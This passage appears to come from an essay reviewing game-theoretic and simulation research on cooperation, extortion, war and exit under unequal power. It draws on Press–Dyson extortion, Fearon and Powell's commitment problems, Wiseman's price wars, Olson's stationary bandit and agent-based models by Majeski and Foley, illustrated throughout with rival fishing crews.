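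That last result is less reassuring for the weak than it looks. A weak tit-for-tat player works alone once and then goes on strike, which lowers its own payoff by 0.7 a round and the stronger side's by 0.5. A weak agent would do better to keep working if its stronger partner never works. Once the strong can count on this, they get 0.5 a round by shirking and only 0.1 by sharing the work, so repetition no longer protects anyone. Colnaghi and colleagues considered unconditional cooperation only in a supplementary comparison, so the weak agents in their main model are more stubborn than is in their interest. The threat to strike has the same credibility problem as the rowers' threat to fight.

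It also matters that the roles change. An agent that carries the load today can expect others to carry it when it is the strong one, and two opportunists that swap places average 0.6 in the opening round, the same as two that share. A crew that is always weaker never gets a turn as the strong one.

In both games, cooperation became rarer as α rose, and the decline was steeper when *w* was high. Players in the model never make mistakes, and the model has only two building blocks, so it can't show whether a more forgiving form of reciprocity would last longer.

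### Exploiting those who do not hit back

The opportunist chooses its victims by strength, while the philosopher Peter Danielson had earlier studied agents that choose theirs by strategy. In his 1992 book *Artificial Morality*, which Philipps (1994) discusses at length in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, computer programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma once and can read each other's strategies first. The philosopher David Gauthier had proposed the *conditional cooperator*, which cooperates with anyone who will cooperate with it. Danielson asked why a rational agent should spare partners that would cooperate whatever it did. His *reciprocal cooperator* exploits such partners and cooperates only with those whose cooperation depends on its own.

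Philipps uses payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. In a population of 20% unconditional cooperators, 40% conditional cooperators, 30% reciprocal cooperators and 10% that always defect, the conditional cooperators average 1.9 and the reciprocal ones 2.1. The whole difference comes from the reciprocal cooperators exploiting the unconditional ones, who average 1.2 and dwindle. The reciprocal cooperators therefore gain ground on the more tolerant conditional cooperators until the unconditional ones are gone, after which the two types earn the same.

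Exploiting unconditional cooperators helps cooperation as a whole, because outright defectors benefit from them. Tolerant strategies spare unconditional cooperators and so help defectors survive. Cooperation collapsed in a similar way in García and van Veelen's simulations of the repeated game. Gauthier replied that Danielson had made a moral monster. Philipps also objects, comparing the policy to that of a farmer who kills all the rabbits in his fields to starve the foxes.

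In *Competition among cooperators* (2002), Danielson let different reciprocal strategies compete in various games. Reciprocity was necessary but not sufficient for the best cooperative outcome. Some of his simulated populations went through unstable cycles of changing preferences, and others formed hierarchies in which reciprocators exploited fellow cooperators.

For the crews, it matters whether a victim is naive or weak. An agent that cooperates out of naivety can be replaced by one that retaliates, which ends the exploitation. Rowers who can't hurt a trawler crew look just as safe to exploit, but fiercer rowers in the same small boat couldn't hurt the trawler crew either, so the supply of victims may never run out.

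### Holding a partner to an unequal split

Exploiting a partner outright ends the partnership if the partner can respond. A subtler strategy keeps the partner cooperating while taking most of the gain. *Nice Invincible Strategy for the Average-Payoff IPD* (Wang and Lin, 2020) describes a result that Press and Dyson published in 2012. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, even a player who remembers only the last round can fix the relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other does.

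The payoffs are Axelrod's 5, 3, 1 and 0 for both players. An *extortionate* strategy guarantees that its user's gain above the 1 point each player gets from mutual defection is a fixed multiple of the partner's gain. For a multiple of three, the quantity to control is (own points − 1) − 3 × (partner's points − 1).

| Last round | Points (extortioner, partner) | Quantity to control | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next |
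|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3, 3 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only the partner defected | 0, 5 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only the extortioner defected | 5, 0 | +7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

The extortioner sets each chance of switching in proportion to the third column. After a round in which it cooperated, it stops cooperating with a chance of 4/26 or 13/26. After a round in which it defected, it resumes cooperating with a chance of 7/26 or 0. Over a long game it must stop as often as it resumes, because it can't stop twice without resuming in between. The negative and positive entries therefore cancel, and the quantity averages zero. Even a cleverer partner with a longer memory can't change that average, because the partner influences only how often each kind of round occurs.

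A partner that always cooperates with the extortioner averages 1.91, while the extortioner averages 3.73. If the partner always defects, both get 1. The partner does best by cooperating fully and accepting a quarter of the joint gain.

### Extortion in a crowd

Extortion needs no advantage in strength, so both players can try it. Each would then have to gain three times as much as the other, which is possible only if neither gains anything, so both end up with a payoff of 1.

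A *generous* strategy also fixes a relation between the two players' payoffs, but measures them from the 3 points each earns when both cooperate. Its user falls short of 3 by a set multiple of the partner's shortfall. For a multiple of three, one such strategy always cooperates after both players cooperate or after it alone defects. It cooperates with probability 2/11 after the partner alone defects and 4/11 after both defect. The table gives the average payoff of the strategy on the left against each partner.

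| | Extortioner | Generous | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Extortioner** | 1 | 2.5 | 3.73 | 1 |
| **Generous** | 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 0.69 |
| **Always cooperate** | 1.91 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Always defect** | 1 | 2.23 | 5 | 1 |

The extortioner beats the generous player 2.5 to 1.5 when they meet, but in a large population generous players replace extortioners, whichever is more common at the start. Among extortioners, who get 1 from each other, a generous newcomer gets 1.5. Among generous players, who get 3 from each other, an extortionate newcomer gets 2.5. Like tit for tat players, generous players can still be gradually displaced by unconditional cooperators, and they can't invade a population of defectors one at a time.

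Whether an extortioner outscores generous players depends on the size of the group. When three players all play one another, a single extortioner averages 2.5 and the two generous players average 2.25. With one extortioner among four players the averages are equal, and among five or more the generous players average more. A bay with three crews, or a rivalry among three great powers, is closer to the head-to-head case than to the large population.

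Roles matter as much as numbers. Unequal power determines which side makes the demand. If the strong extort only the weak and never play each other, they avoid the deadlock that makes extortion fail. Nothing then pushes the number of extortioners back down, as in Selten's result about conflicts with fixed roles.

### Refusing and leaving

When one player extorts another, the side that can't or won't adapt has the advantage. Cooperating is the victim's best reply only if it has no better partner and the extortioner will never change. A victim that defects for good lowers its own payoff by 0.91 a round and the extortioner's by 2.73, so an extortioner that can learn has reason to demand less.

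A partner's ability to leave limits how much an extortioner can demand. Against an extortioner with multiple χ, a fully cooperative partner averages (12 + 3χ)/(2 + 3χ). At χ = 10, the partner averages 1.31 and the extortioner 4.13. If the partner could earn 2 elsewhere, it would leave any extortioner that demanded a multiple above 2.67. If it could earn 3 with a partner that simply cooperates, it would tolerate no extortion. Laboratory experiments, discussed later, have tested what people do with this kind of power.

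In some relationships, one side can cheat and the other can walk away. *The Evolution of Cooperative Strategies for Asymmetric Social Interactions* (Rieskamp and Todd, 2006) simulated one of these, the *investment game*. An investor gives a trustee any part of 10 points, the sum triples, and the trustee returns any share of it, or nothing. If the trustee keeps everything and the investor then stops investing for good, the trustee loses all future gains. So if the probability of another round is 0.99, the trustee does better by returning up to 99% of the tripled sum each round than by keeping it all once. At a probability of 0.75, the figure would be 75%.

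In Rieskamp and Todd's simulations, the strategies that sustained cooperation reacted more sharply to exploitation than the strategies that sustained it in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperation broke down more easily and was much harder to restore. A trustee that has cheated can't restart cooperation itself, because only the investor can invest. Unequal roles may therefore favour strategies closer to grim trigger than to a forgiving rule.

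The worse an offer is, the less a player loses by refusing it. In the *ultimatum game*, one side proposes how to divide a prize and the other accepts or rejects, and rejection leaves both with nothing. Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty (2026), in *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game*, reduced the choice to an equal split or a tiny share, and fixed who proposes. Only the unequal split is evolutionarily stable in a single meeting, but fair splits can also be stable when the game is repeated. In shorter games, fairness comes from proposers and responders who both copy what the other side last offered or demanded. Above a critical length, it comes from proposers who copy and responders who always demand half.

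A responder who turns down a twentieth of the prize loses that twentieth, but the proposer loses the other nineteen. When the rowers fought for the fishing ground, they lost by it and the trawler crew still gained. The weaker side can hold out far more easily when the stronger side needs its consent. Holding out helps the rowers if the trawler crew needs them to work the nets, but not if the crew only wants their fishing ground.

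### Never losing and never striking first

Generous players prosper in large populations by accepting defeat in individual matches. Wang and Lin asked whether a player could avoid defeat without becoming an aggressor. They call a strategy *invincible* if no opponent can achieve a higher average payoff against it over endless rounds, and proved that a strategy with a memory of one round is invincible exactly when it meets these conditions:

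- After mutual defection it always defects.
- After the opponent's unprovoked defection it doesn't always cooperate.
- Its chance of cooperating after the opponent's unprovoked defection and its chance of cooperating after its own add up to no more than 1.

The last condition makes the player at least as quick to stop being exploited as to stop exploiting. None of the conditions restricts what the player does after mutual cooperation, so an invincible strategy can also be nice. Tit for tat and grim trigger qualify, as does a player that cooperates with probability 0.2 after being exploited and 0.7 after exploiting. All extortionate strategies are also invincible, but an opponent facing a nice invincible player can secure the full 3 points by always cooperating.

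If two players with this protection both defect once, perhaps by accident, they will keep defecting, whereas generous players can return to cooperation. The proof also assumes endless play, in which one early loss has no effect on the average. Wang and Lin note that when future payoffs count for less than present ones, a strategy that never falls behind has to defect in the first round. A nice player therefore risks falling behind in that round and must be able to survive the loss.

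Wang and Lin's players have the same payoffs, so unequal power creates a further difficulty. In Colnaghi and colleagues' donation game with α = 0.5, each round of mutual cooperation earns the stronger side 0.1 and the weaker side 1.1. If the stronger side cares only about its own total, it will cooperate when *w* is above 0.8. But if it refuses to fall behind, it can't sustain cooperation at any *w*, because each round of cooperation narrows its lead by one point.

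## Theory: when losers are removed and winners grow

In the games so far, the loser of one round was usually there for the next. Patience has therefore mostly favoured tolerance, because the more an agent cares about the future, the more it loses when a partner stops cooperating. But if the trawler crew sinks the rowing boat and the rowers never return, nobody is left to cut its nets in revenge, and it keeps their share of the fish for ever. The more the crew cares about the future, the more it values that share, so patience can become a reason to attack.

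### One decisive war

Suppose the bay yields a catch worth 1 each round. Two crews can divide it peacefully or fight a single war, after which the loser leaves permanently and the winner takes the whole catch. Power means the ability to win that war, and the stronger crew wins with probability 0.6. Fighting reduces each crew's payoff by 5, win or lose. Both crews *discount* the future, valuing a payoff one round away at δ times the same payoff today. A patient crew has a δ close to 1. δ enters the formulas in the same way as the continuation probability *w*.

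The whole future catch is worth 1/(1 − δ). An equal split gives the stronger crew 0.5/(1 − δ), while war gives it 0.6/(1 − δ) − 5 on average. It prefers war if

0.1/(1 − δ) > 5,

or **δ > 0.98**. The crew pays 5 once and gains, on average, an extra tenth of the catch in every round. An impatient crew wouldn't think that worth the price. McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, reached the same conclusion for adversaries who can't write complete contracts: open conflict becomes more likely as the future becomes more important. Their laboratory experiment bore this out.

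However, the crews don't have to split the catch equally. The table shows what each crew expects from war and which peaceful shares would leave both at least as well off.

| δ | Value of the whole future catch | War, stronger crew | War, weaker crew | Stronger crew's share that beats war for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 7 | 3 | 35–85% |
| 0.98 | 50 | 25 | 15 | 50–70% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 55 | 35 | 55–65% |
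| 0.999 | 1,000 | 595 | 395 | 59.5–60.5% |

The range narrows as the crews become more patient, but it never closes, because war always destroys 10 units that a peaceful division can give to the crews. The stronger crew's advantage doesn't explain why anyone fights, only why that crew gets more than half.

Fearon (1995) made this the central puzzle about war in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that two sides could draw lots for a prize they can't divide, with the same odds that war would give them, and avoid the losses of fighting, so indivisibility doesn't solve the puzzle. The difficulty is getting the loser of the draw to leave.

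Whether patience makes war more attractive also depends on the kind of damage war does. A one-off loss of 5 becomes negligible over a long enough future. If war instead permanently ruins a fraction of the fishing ground, the total loss keeps growing over time. The stronger crew then expects 0.6 of whatever is left, so if war destroys more than a sixth of the catch, the crew does better with an equal split, however patient it is.

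### Promises that can't bind

Fearon found two convincing reasons why rational opponents might still fight. One is that each side knows its own strength and resolve better than the other does and has an incentive to exaggerate them, so they may fail to find a division that both would accept. Powell doubts that this explains long wars, because both sides learn a great deal about each other in a few years of fighting. He also notes that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted.

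The other reason, called a *commitment problem*, applies even when both sides know everything. Suppose the rowers are building a bigger boat, and both crews know it will improve the rowers' chance of winning from the next round onwards. The rowers would gladly promise to keep to today's division if the trawler crew left them alone. But once the boat is afloat they will want a larger share, and nobody on the bay can hold them to the promise.

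With δ at 0.98, war today is worth 25 to the trawler crew. If the crew waits, the most the rowers can give it this round is the whole catch, worth 1. Its later payoffs depend on who sets the terms.

In Fearon's model, the rising side sets the terms and leaves the declining side only what war would then be worth. If the rowers' chance of winning rises from 0.40 to 0.42, war would then be worth 0.58 × 50 − 5 = 24 to the trawler crew. Waiting is therefore worth 1 + 0.98 × 24, or about 24.5, which is less than attacking now is worth, so the trawler crew attacks. It does so whenever the rowers' chance would rise above 0.41. Powell works out a condition for the opposite case, in which the declining side keeps everything except what the rising side could get by fighting. The rowers' chance then has to rise above 0.61 before the trawler crew attacks.

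Powell's general condition for war is

δ*M*′ − *M* > *S*,

where *M* and *M*′ are what the rising side can secure by fighting now and next round, and *S* is what the two sides together would save by not fighting, here 10. He shows that the same condition accounts for several kinds of war that look quite different.

The trawler crew in this example may have a reason to fight even if it doesn't fear an attack. Fearon stresses that a declining power fights because it dislikes the peace it would later have to accept. This is a serious problem for conditional tolerance, because good behaviour by the rowers doesn't remove that motive, though giving up some of their new strength might. Under the old European practice of "compensation", states that gained territory were expected to let others make matching gains, which Fearon interprets as weakening the case for attacking them.

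### Striking first and giving way slowly

A commitment problem can also arise when the first attacker has an advantage. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Tit for tat can't protect them, no matter how long they could have lived in peace, because whoever is shot can't retaliate.

Suppose, for example, that the trawler crew wins with probability 0.71 if it attacks first and 0.49 if the rowers do. At δ = 0.98, the crew needs 61% of the catch to make peace as good as attacking, and the rowers need 41%. Together they need more than the whole catch. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often large enough to cause war by themselves. European leaders in 1914 thought striking first mattered enormously, yet they had been at peace with the same weapons before that July. Fearon thinks it more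 plausible that such advantages shrink the range of workable bargains and make other problems harder to solve.

A prize can also be a source of strength, like the ice house or a strategic hill. Each concession then leaves the weaker side facing a stronger rival, which gives it a reason to fight immediately. Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996) models two states bargaining over such territory. According to Powell, the states never fight if small concessions change the odds only slightly. Instead, one side makes a series of demands, each of which leaves the other indifferent between fighting and giving in.

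This can go on for a long time. Suppose each crew's chance of winning equals its share of the ground, war costs 5, and δ is 0.98. The equation in Powell's account implies that the crew making the demands gains another 0.2% of the ground each round. If it starts with half, it has nine tenths after 200 rounds. At that point the other crew expects nothing from a war, so it gives up the rest. The crew making the demands takes all the ground without fighting, but it has not been tolerant.

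If holding one piece of ground, such as a mountain pass, abruptly changes the odds of winning, the threatened side may fight to keep it. Powell finds that even a small jump in those odds can be enough to cause a war when war brings only a one-off loss and both sides are very patient. If war permanently destroys a fifth of the benefits, the jump in the chance of winning must be at least a quarter to guarantee a war.

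### The running cost of peace

So far peace has been free, but two armed crews that don't trust each other may have to pay for guards every night. If each spends *g* a round, only 1 − 2*g* of the catch is left to divide. The survivor of a war can send its guards home. The total cost of war is still 10, while the total cost of guarding is 2*g*/(1 − δ), so war beats every peaceful division if

*g* > 5(1 − δ).

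At δ = 0.98, each crew spends more than a tenth of the catch on guards. At δ = 0.99, a twentieth is enough. Both crews would still do better if they agreed to disarm, but neither can trust the other to do it. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower feared that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might force the United States to consider starting a war, though he apparently thought deterrence could work.

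McBride and Skaperdas (2005), in *Explaining Conflict in Low-Income Countries*, combine two conditions: adversaries can't enforce long-term agreements about arms, and open conflict, unlike peace, changes their future positions. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, had already argued that war can have compounding rewards, even when neither side misjudges the other's strength, if doing better than an opponent today means doing better again tomorrow. A side that settles peacefully then shares today's prize and also gives up the chance of a permanent advantage.

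### Fighting until one is left

The rowers' new boat changed the balance of power once, but real rivals gain and lose strength repeatedly. Wiseman (2017), in *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?*, studied competing firms in this situation. Each firm's power is its accumulated financial strength, which everyone can see and which rises and falls partly at random. A run of low profits can bankrupt a firm, and a bankrupt firm never returns. Any firm can start a price war and continue it until either it or all its rivals are bankrupt. The better-funded firm is more likely to survive.

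In an ordinary repeated game, patient players can sustain cooperation as one equilibrium among many, which economists call a *folk theorem*. Wiseman proves, however, that when firms that meet his conditions are patient enough, every Nash equilibrium has a price war that begins almost immediately, in discounted time, and continues until at most one firm is left.

Suppose the two crews take turns being stronger, and the stronger one would win a war with probability 0.6. A very patient crew can wait until it is stronger and then attack, so it won't accept a peace that gives it less than about 0.6 of the future catch. If both crews are very patient, their demands add up to about 1.2 times the future catch, so no way of sharing it will satisfy both.

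The weaker crew would promise the leader a larger share to prevent an attack. But once the weaker crew takes the lead, it will prefer war to giving up that share. The leader expects this, so it attacks while it still has the advantage.

How patient the crews have to be depends on how quickly the lead changes. Let *h* be the chance that it changes hands in any round. The most generous peace possible gives the whole catch to whichever crew is ahead. The current leader's expected share *n* rounds from now is then ½ + ½(1 − 2*h*)ⁿ, which makes peace worth

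0.5/(1 − δ) + 0.5/(1 − δ(1 − 2*h*))

to it in total. Comparing this with 0.6/(1 − δ) − 5 gives the value of δ above which even this peace fails:

| Average time until the lead changes | Peace can't last if δ is above |
|---|---|
| 2 rounds | 0.982 |
| 10 rounds | 0.986 |
| 100 rounds | 0.996 |
| 1,000 rounds | 0.9995 |
| Never | no limit |

The danger of patience depends mainly on how fast power shifts. Concessions can keep a leader from fighting if it expects to stay ahead for as long as it cares about, but not if it expects to lose its lead soon.

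In this example, four out of ten leaders that start the war are eliminated. If ten firms fight to the end, at least nine disappear, even though all of them played an equilibrium strategy. Aggression outlasts tolerance here as a policy, but most of the agents that use it are eliminated.

### What the exit result assumes

Wiseman's theorem assumes that firms can avoid bankruptcy if they share the market, that they can also bankrupt each other, and that no firm's financial position is permanent. The main version also assumes that no new firms enter the market.

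Wiseman gives some examples that fit his theory. During a price war between 1824 and 1826, Cornelius Vanderbilt's Union Line at one point carried steamboat passengers between New Jersey and Manhattan for free and gave them dinner. Its poorer competitor eventually collapsed. But Wiseman acknowledges that many more industries have several firms and a stable structure, so at least one of his conditions must often fail. One failed for the American railroad cartel of the 1880s, because courts relieved bankrupt railroads of most of their fixed costs and told them to cut prices to win business. A price war couldn't remove these railroads, so the usual threats of retaliation still worked.

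Firms that are only moderately patient have more options. In one of Wiseman's examples, an equal split of the profit collapses, but a peace that gives the stronger firm 90% survives. In another, the firms cooperate while they are equally strong and fight when one gets ahead. The number of rivals also matters. In one case, two or four firms can cooperate but three can't.

Wiseman suggests that the same reasoning applies to countries. Powell had argued that rapid shifts in military power lead to war, but conceded that differences in economic growth usually shift it too slowly to cause one. Wiseman replies that the prospect of a large change can cause a war now even if the change would be gradual. *War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems* (Krainin and Wiseman, 2016) models bargaining among any number of countries whose military strength varies at random. Change over time seems to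 be essential, since *Multilateral War Bargaining* (Krainin, 2014) found that three fully informed countries always avoid war when nothing changes from one period to the next.

### When the poorer side fights harder

Garfinkel and Skaperdas's argument works only if winners keep their advantage. In *The Paradox of Power* (1991), the economist Jack Hirshleifer gave a reason to doubt that they always do. In his model, power again means resources, and neither side is ever eliminated. Each side divides its resources between production and fighting. Everything they produce goes into a common pot, and the two fighting efforts determine each side's share.

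In the simplest version, a side's share of the pot equals its share of the total fighting effort. Suppose one side has 140 units of resources and the other has 60. In equilibrium, both put 50 into fighting. They use their remaining 90 and 10 units to produce a pot of 100, and each takes half. The outcome is the same for any division of the 200 units that leaves the poorer side with at least 50.

The poorer side puts a larger share of its resources into fighting because it would gain little by producing more and a lot by taking more of what its rival produces. The richer side could put in the same share, but every extra unit it puts into fighting reduces the total output the two sides are competing for, most of which it produces itself.

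This depends on how decisive fighting is. Hirshleifer represents decisiveness by an exponent *m*: the ratio of the two shares equals the ratio of the fighting efforts raised to the power *m*. If the sides start with 90 and 10, the model gives these results:

| Decisiveness *m* | Richer side ends with | Poorer side ends with | Ratio (9 to 1 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.8 | 21.6 | 2.2 to 1 |
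| 2 | 56.4 | 11.2 | 5.0 to 1 |
| 3 | 62.3 | 6.9 | 9.0 to 1 |
| 4 | 65.9 | 4.8 | 13.7 to 1 |

If each round's income became the next round's resources, the gap between rivals would close when *m* is 1 or 2, barely change when *m* is 3, and widen when *m* is 4. The widening is the compounding that Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe. Elimination is the extreme case, because one victory also determines how income is divided in every later round.

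The paradox of power isn't much of an argument for tolerance, though. In the example with 140 and 60 units, the two sides waste half their combined resources on fighting. The paradox shows only that being richer may not make aggression worthwhile.

### Worth more alive or gone

The opposing results can be put into one inequality. Let *y* be what the stronger side can count on each round while its rival is there, and *z* what it would get alone. If it wins a war with probability *p* and fighting costs it *C*, it prefers war when

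***pz* − *y* > *C*(1 − δ).**

As δ approaches 1, the right-hand side approaches zero, and only the sign of the left-hand side matters. If *pz* is greater than *y*, eliminating the rival is worth more than keeping it, and enough patience leads to war. If *y* is greater, no amount of patience makes war worthwhile. The commitment problem affects *y*, because a rival's generous promise is worth nothing to the stronger side if it expects the rival to break it.

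When two crews divide a fixed catch equally, *y* is half of *z*, so any chance of winning above 50% will eventually tempt a patient crew to fight. In one of Wiseman's examples, costs rise steeply with output, so two firms can produce more cheaply than one. If their joint profit is 1.5 times what a monopolist would earn, a patient firm needs a better than 75% chance of winning before a fight becomes tempting.

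In another example, two shops stand at opposite ends of a street. Customers prefer the nearer shop, and a shop left alone would still choose to serve only its own half of the street. Each shop therefore earns a quarter of a unit whether or not the other exists. Because a shop gains nothing by removing its rival, peace can last even if that shop would be certain to win.

A rival may also be useful against third parties. In a version of Wiseman's model where new firms can enter at a small cost, a lone monopolist may attract challengers that think they can beat it. Several established firms can make entry far less attractive by promising to fight any newcomer together. Wiseman shows that this threat can support lasting cooperation among patient firms that would otherwise fight until one was left, although other equilibria exist.

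The economist Mancur Olson described the most unequal case in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). A roving bandit takes everything it can carry, because the next bandit will take whatever it leaves. A stationary bandit controls one territory and expects to stay. It does better by taking a regular, limited share, so that its subjects still have a reason to work, and by protecting them from other bandits.

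Suppose the rowers produce 1 − *t* a round when the bandit takes a fraction *t* of their catch. The bandit's income is then *t*(1 − *t*), which peaks at 0.25 when *t* = 0.5. If it could instead seize a full catch of 1 today and get nothing afterwards, taking half each round would earn it more when 0.25/(1 − δ) > 1, or δ > 0.75. Patience protects the weaker side here because the bandit's future income depends on its victims. In the larger war example, patience had the opposite effect.

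The bandit's restraint doesn't protect the rowers very well. They have attacked nobody and still lose half of what they catch, so the bandit's policy is a restrained form of aggression. Their safety also depends on the bandit being unable to replace them. If the bandit could remove them without risk and fish the same ground itself for 0.3 a round, their 0.25 would no longer be a reason to keep them. This condition matters again when writers apply the model to a powerful AI.

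## Simulated populations with unequal power

So far we have mostly considered two rivals at a time, or a large population that meets at random. In a real bay, each crew has particular neighbours, some crews go broke, and a good season leaves a crew stronger for the next one. Equations that include all of this quickly become too hard to solve, so researchers write programs in which a population of agents follows simple rules for many rounds, and see which strategies survive. The results depend heavily on which agents the designer makes strong, which ones can leave a bad partner, and whether any agents punish attacks on others.

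### Strong cooperators

Majeski's *Asymmetric Power Among Agents and the Generation and Maintenance of Cooperation* (2004) represents a world of states as a grid of 20 by 20 cells. The simulation starts with 60 agents in random cells. They can't move, and in each round they play a Prisoner's Dilemma against every agent in the four cells next to them. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two defectors lose 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator loses 3.

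Payoffs add to an agent's energy. Every agent also loses energy just by living, and loses more as the grid fills up. An agent dies when its energy runs out or when it gets too old. One that reaches 1,000 units splits its energy equally with a copy of itself, which appears in a random empty cell. One copy in five has a slightly altered strategy.

Majeski tested whether ten cooperators could take over a grid that also held 50 agents that always defect. Cooperators playing grim trigger took over in every run of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but unconditional cooperators never did. He then gave the cooperators one of two kinds of power, either a bonus of 1 on every payoff or the right to refuse. The right to refuse let them ignore a neighbour that had defected in three of their last six meetings, provided they had more energy than that neighbour.

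The table shows how often unconditional cooperators drove the defectors to extinction. The Stag Hunt resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma, except that each player's best outcome is mutual cooperation.

| | No advantage | Bonus on every payoff | Right to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 0 of 5 runs | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| **Chicken** | 0 of 5 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| **Stag Hunt** | 3 of 5 | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

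Across the three games, the cooperators took over in 20% of runs without an advantage and 68% with one. But in more than half of the takeovers with an advantage, cooperation later collapsed into near-universal defection at least once. All of those collapses happened in Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Majeski notes that strategies tend to become easier to exploit during long cooperative periods. Similarly, unconditional cooperators spread by chance in García and van Veelen's simulations.

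Some of these comparisons rest on very few runs. A strategy that succeeds one time in five has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row, so the bonus may have made no difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Stag Hunt, the success rate was 60% both with and without the bonus.

A more serious limitation is that only cooperators had either kind of power in the runs that Majeski reports. The results show that cooperators do better when they are strong, but not whether cooperation does better when strength is unequal. Defectors could have used the same advantages. Majeski attributes their extinction to the losses they inflict on one another once cooperators start avoiding them. With the right to refuse, two neighbouring defectors could ignore each other and stop losing 1 a round. The bonus would raise their payoff from −1 to 0.

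Neither advantage helped cooperators in Deadlock, a game where both sides prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation. A trawler crew that wins more than eight fights in ten has a similar preference in the contest for the fishing ground.

Majeski reports that if agents never die of old age, cooperation becomes far less likely and the mix of strategies changes much more slowly. A rich exploiter that never ages can presumably hold its place as long as it has neighbours to exploit.

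### The right to refuse

The right to refuse worked better than the bonus. It let unconditional cooperators take over in 87% of runs, compared with 50% for the bonus. It also made cooperation more durable. In Chicken, tit-for-tat players took over in every run, whether or not they had an advantage. Cooperation later collapsed in every run without the right to refuse and in none with it.

The Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs explain why. Suppose a cooperator has three neighbours that cooperate and one that defects. Each round, it gains 3 in total from the cooperators and loses 3 to the defector, so it breaks even before its cost of living. If the defector's other three neighbours also defect, the defector loses 3 in total to them and gains 3 from the cooperator, so it breaks even too. If the cooperator then refuses to deal with the defector, the cooperator earns 3 a round and the defector loses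 3.

An unconditional cooperator with this right in effect becomes conditionally tolerant, because it deals with its neighbours only as long as they mostly cooperate. When they don't, it withdraws instead of retaliating, so it avoids the losses of a fight.

However, only the richer of two agents can refuse the other. Majeski included this restriction because weak states often lack choices that powerful ones have. As a result, exploitation can leave an agent unable to escape. If an agent loses 3 a round to a neighbour who gains 3, the victim can't leave unless the neighbour is losing more elsewhere.

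### Avoiding bullies

Foley, Smead and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding the Bullies*, let agents of every rank choose whom to visit. Power here is the ability to win fights. Each agent has a fixed rank, and when two agents fight over a resource, the higher-ranked one gets a reward *f* between 0 and 1. With the payoffs in their main simulations, a meeting between unequal agents looks like this, with the stronger side's payoff first:

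| | Weaker side plays Hawk | Weaker side plays Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Stronger side plays Hawk** | *f*, 0 | 1, 0.4 |
| **Stronger side plays Dove** | 0.4, 1 | 0.6, 0.6 |

Every meeting has a host and a visitor, and agents can behave differently in the two roles. They learn by reinforcement, repeating whatever has brought high payoffs before. If *f* is 0, they settle on one of two conventions. Either hosts fight and visitors yield, as in the Bourgeois rule described earlier, or the reverse. Under either convention, an agent that is host and visitor equally often averages 0.7, more than the 0.6 that a dove gets against another dove.

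Foley and colleagues first had agents meet at random. When the top-ranked agent faces a hawk, it gets 0.4 by yielding and *f* by fighting, so it stops following the convention once *f* exceeds 0.4. Above that threshold, it does better by fighting whatever the other side does, and it becomes a bully that plays hawk both at home and away.

Lower-ranked agents win only some of their fights. An agent that outranks a fraction *R* of the others expects *Rf* from fighting a random hawk, so it does best by always fighting when *Rf* > 0.4. In a population of 20, this gives the following numbers of bullies:

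| Reward *f* | Agents that do best by always fighting | Their share of the lowest-ranked agent's opponents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 21% |
| 0.6 | 7 | 37% |
| 0.7 | 9 | 47% |
| 0.8 | 10 | 53% |

The share in the last column determines whether the weakest agents keep to the convention. If the convention is for hosts to fight, the lowest-ranked agent gets 1 from fighting a visitor that yields and 0 from fighting a bully. If it yields instead, it gets 0.6 from a visitor that yields and 0.4 from a bully. It therefore does better by fighting at home only while bullies make up less than half of its visitors. In the simulations, the convention collapsed near *f* = 0.7, which is about where bullies reach that share. The top half of the population then always fought and the bottom half always yielded.

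When agents could learn whom to visit, however, most of the population kept to a convention even when *f* was close to 1. Bullies never made up more than about 20% of the population, and their share fell to about 15% at *f* = 0.9. A visitor who fights a bully at home gets nothing, so agents stopped visiting bullies, without coordinating, and went to hosts they outranked.

But partner choice in this model protects the weak only partly. A bully can still visit whomever it likes, and its hosts can't turn it away. In the convention that survives, visitors fight and hosts yield, so agents avoid the bullies above them and take the larger payoff from those below. Everybody visits the lowest-ranked agent, but it can still play hawk when it visits others, because most hosts have learned to yield.

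A host that yields still gets 0.4 from each visit, so it benefits from being popular. Nobody visits a bully, so it misses these payoffs and gains only from its own visits. The result would be much less reassuring if yielding had a payoff of 0, because any *f* above 0 would then make the top-ranked agent a bully, and a host would gain nothing from being popular.

### When power depends on earnings

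In their last model, Foley and colleagues let an agent's rank depend on its accumulated payoffs. Agents that got on well with others became popular, earned more and rose in rank. They then became aggressive, others stopped visiting them, and they lost their power. Individual agents never settled into a fixed rank or pattern of behaviour, but the convention remained stable across the population, and long-term inequality disappeared.

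This result required both partner choice and ranks that could change. Without partner choice, nobody could have isolated the bullies, and with fixed ranks, the bullies would have kept their power even after being isolated.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas argued that victory can compound, but in Foley and colleagues' model aggressive agents eventually undermine their own success by losing the visitors who helped them rise. A motorboat crew that lives by selling ice to the other crews faces the same risk, since they can buy elsewhere if it starts raiding their nets. A trawler crew that lives off ground it has seized doesn't face this risk, because the rowers never gave it anything they could withhold.

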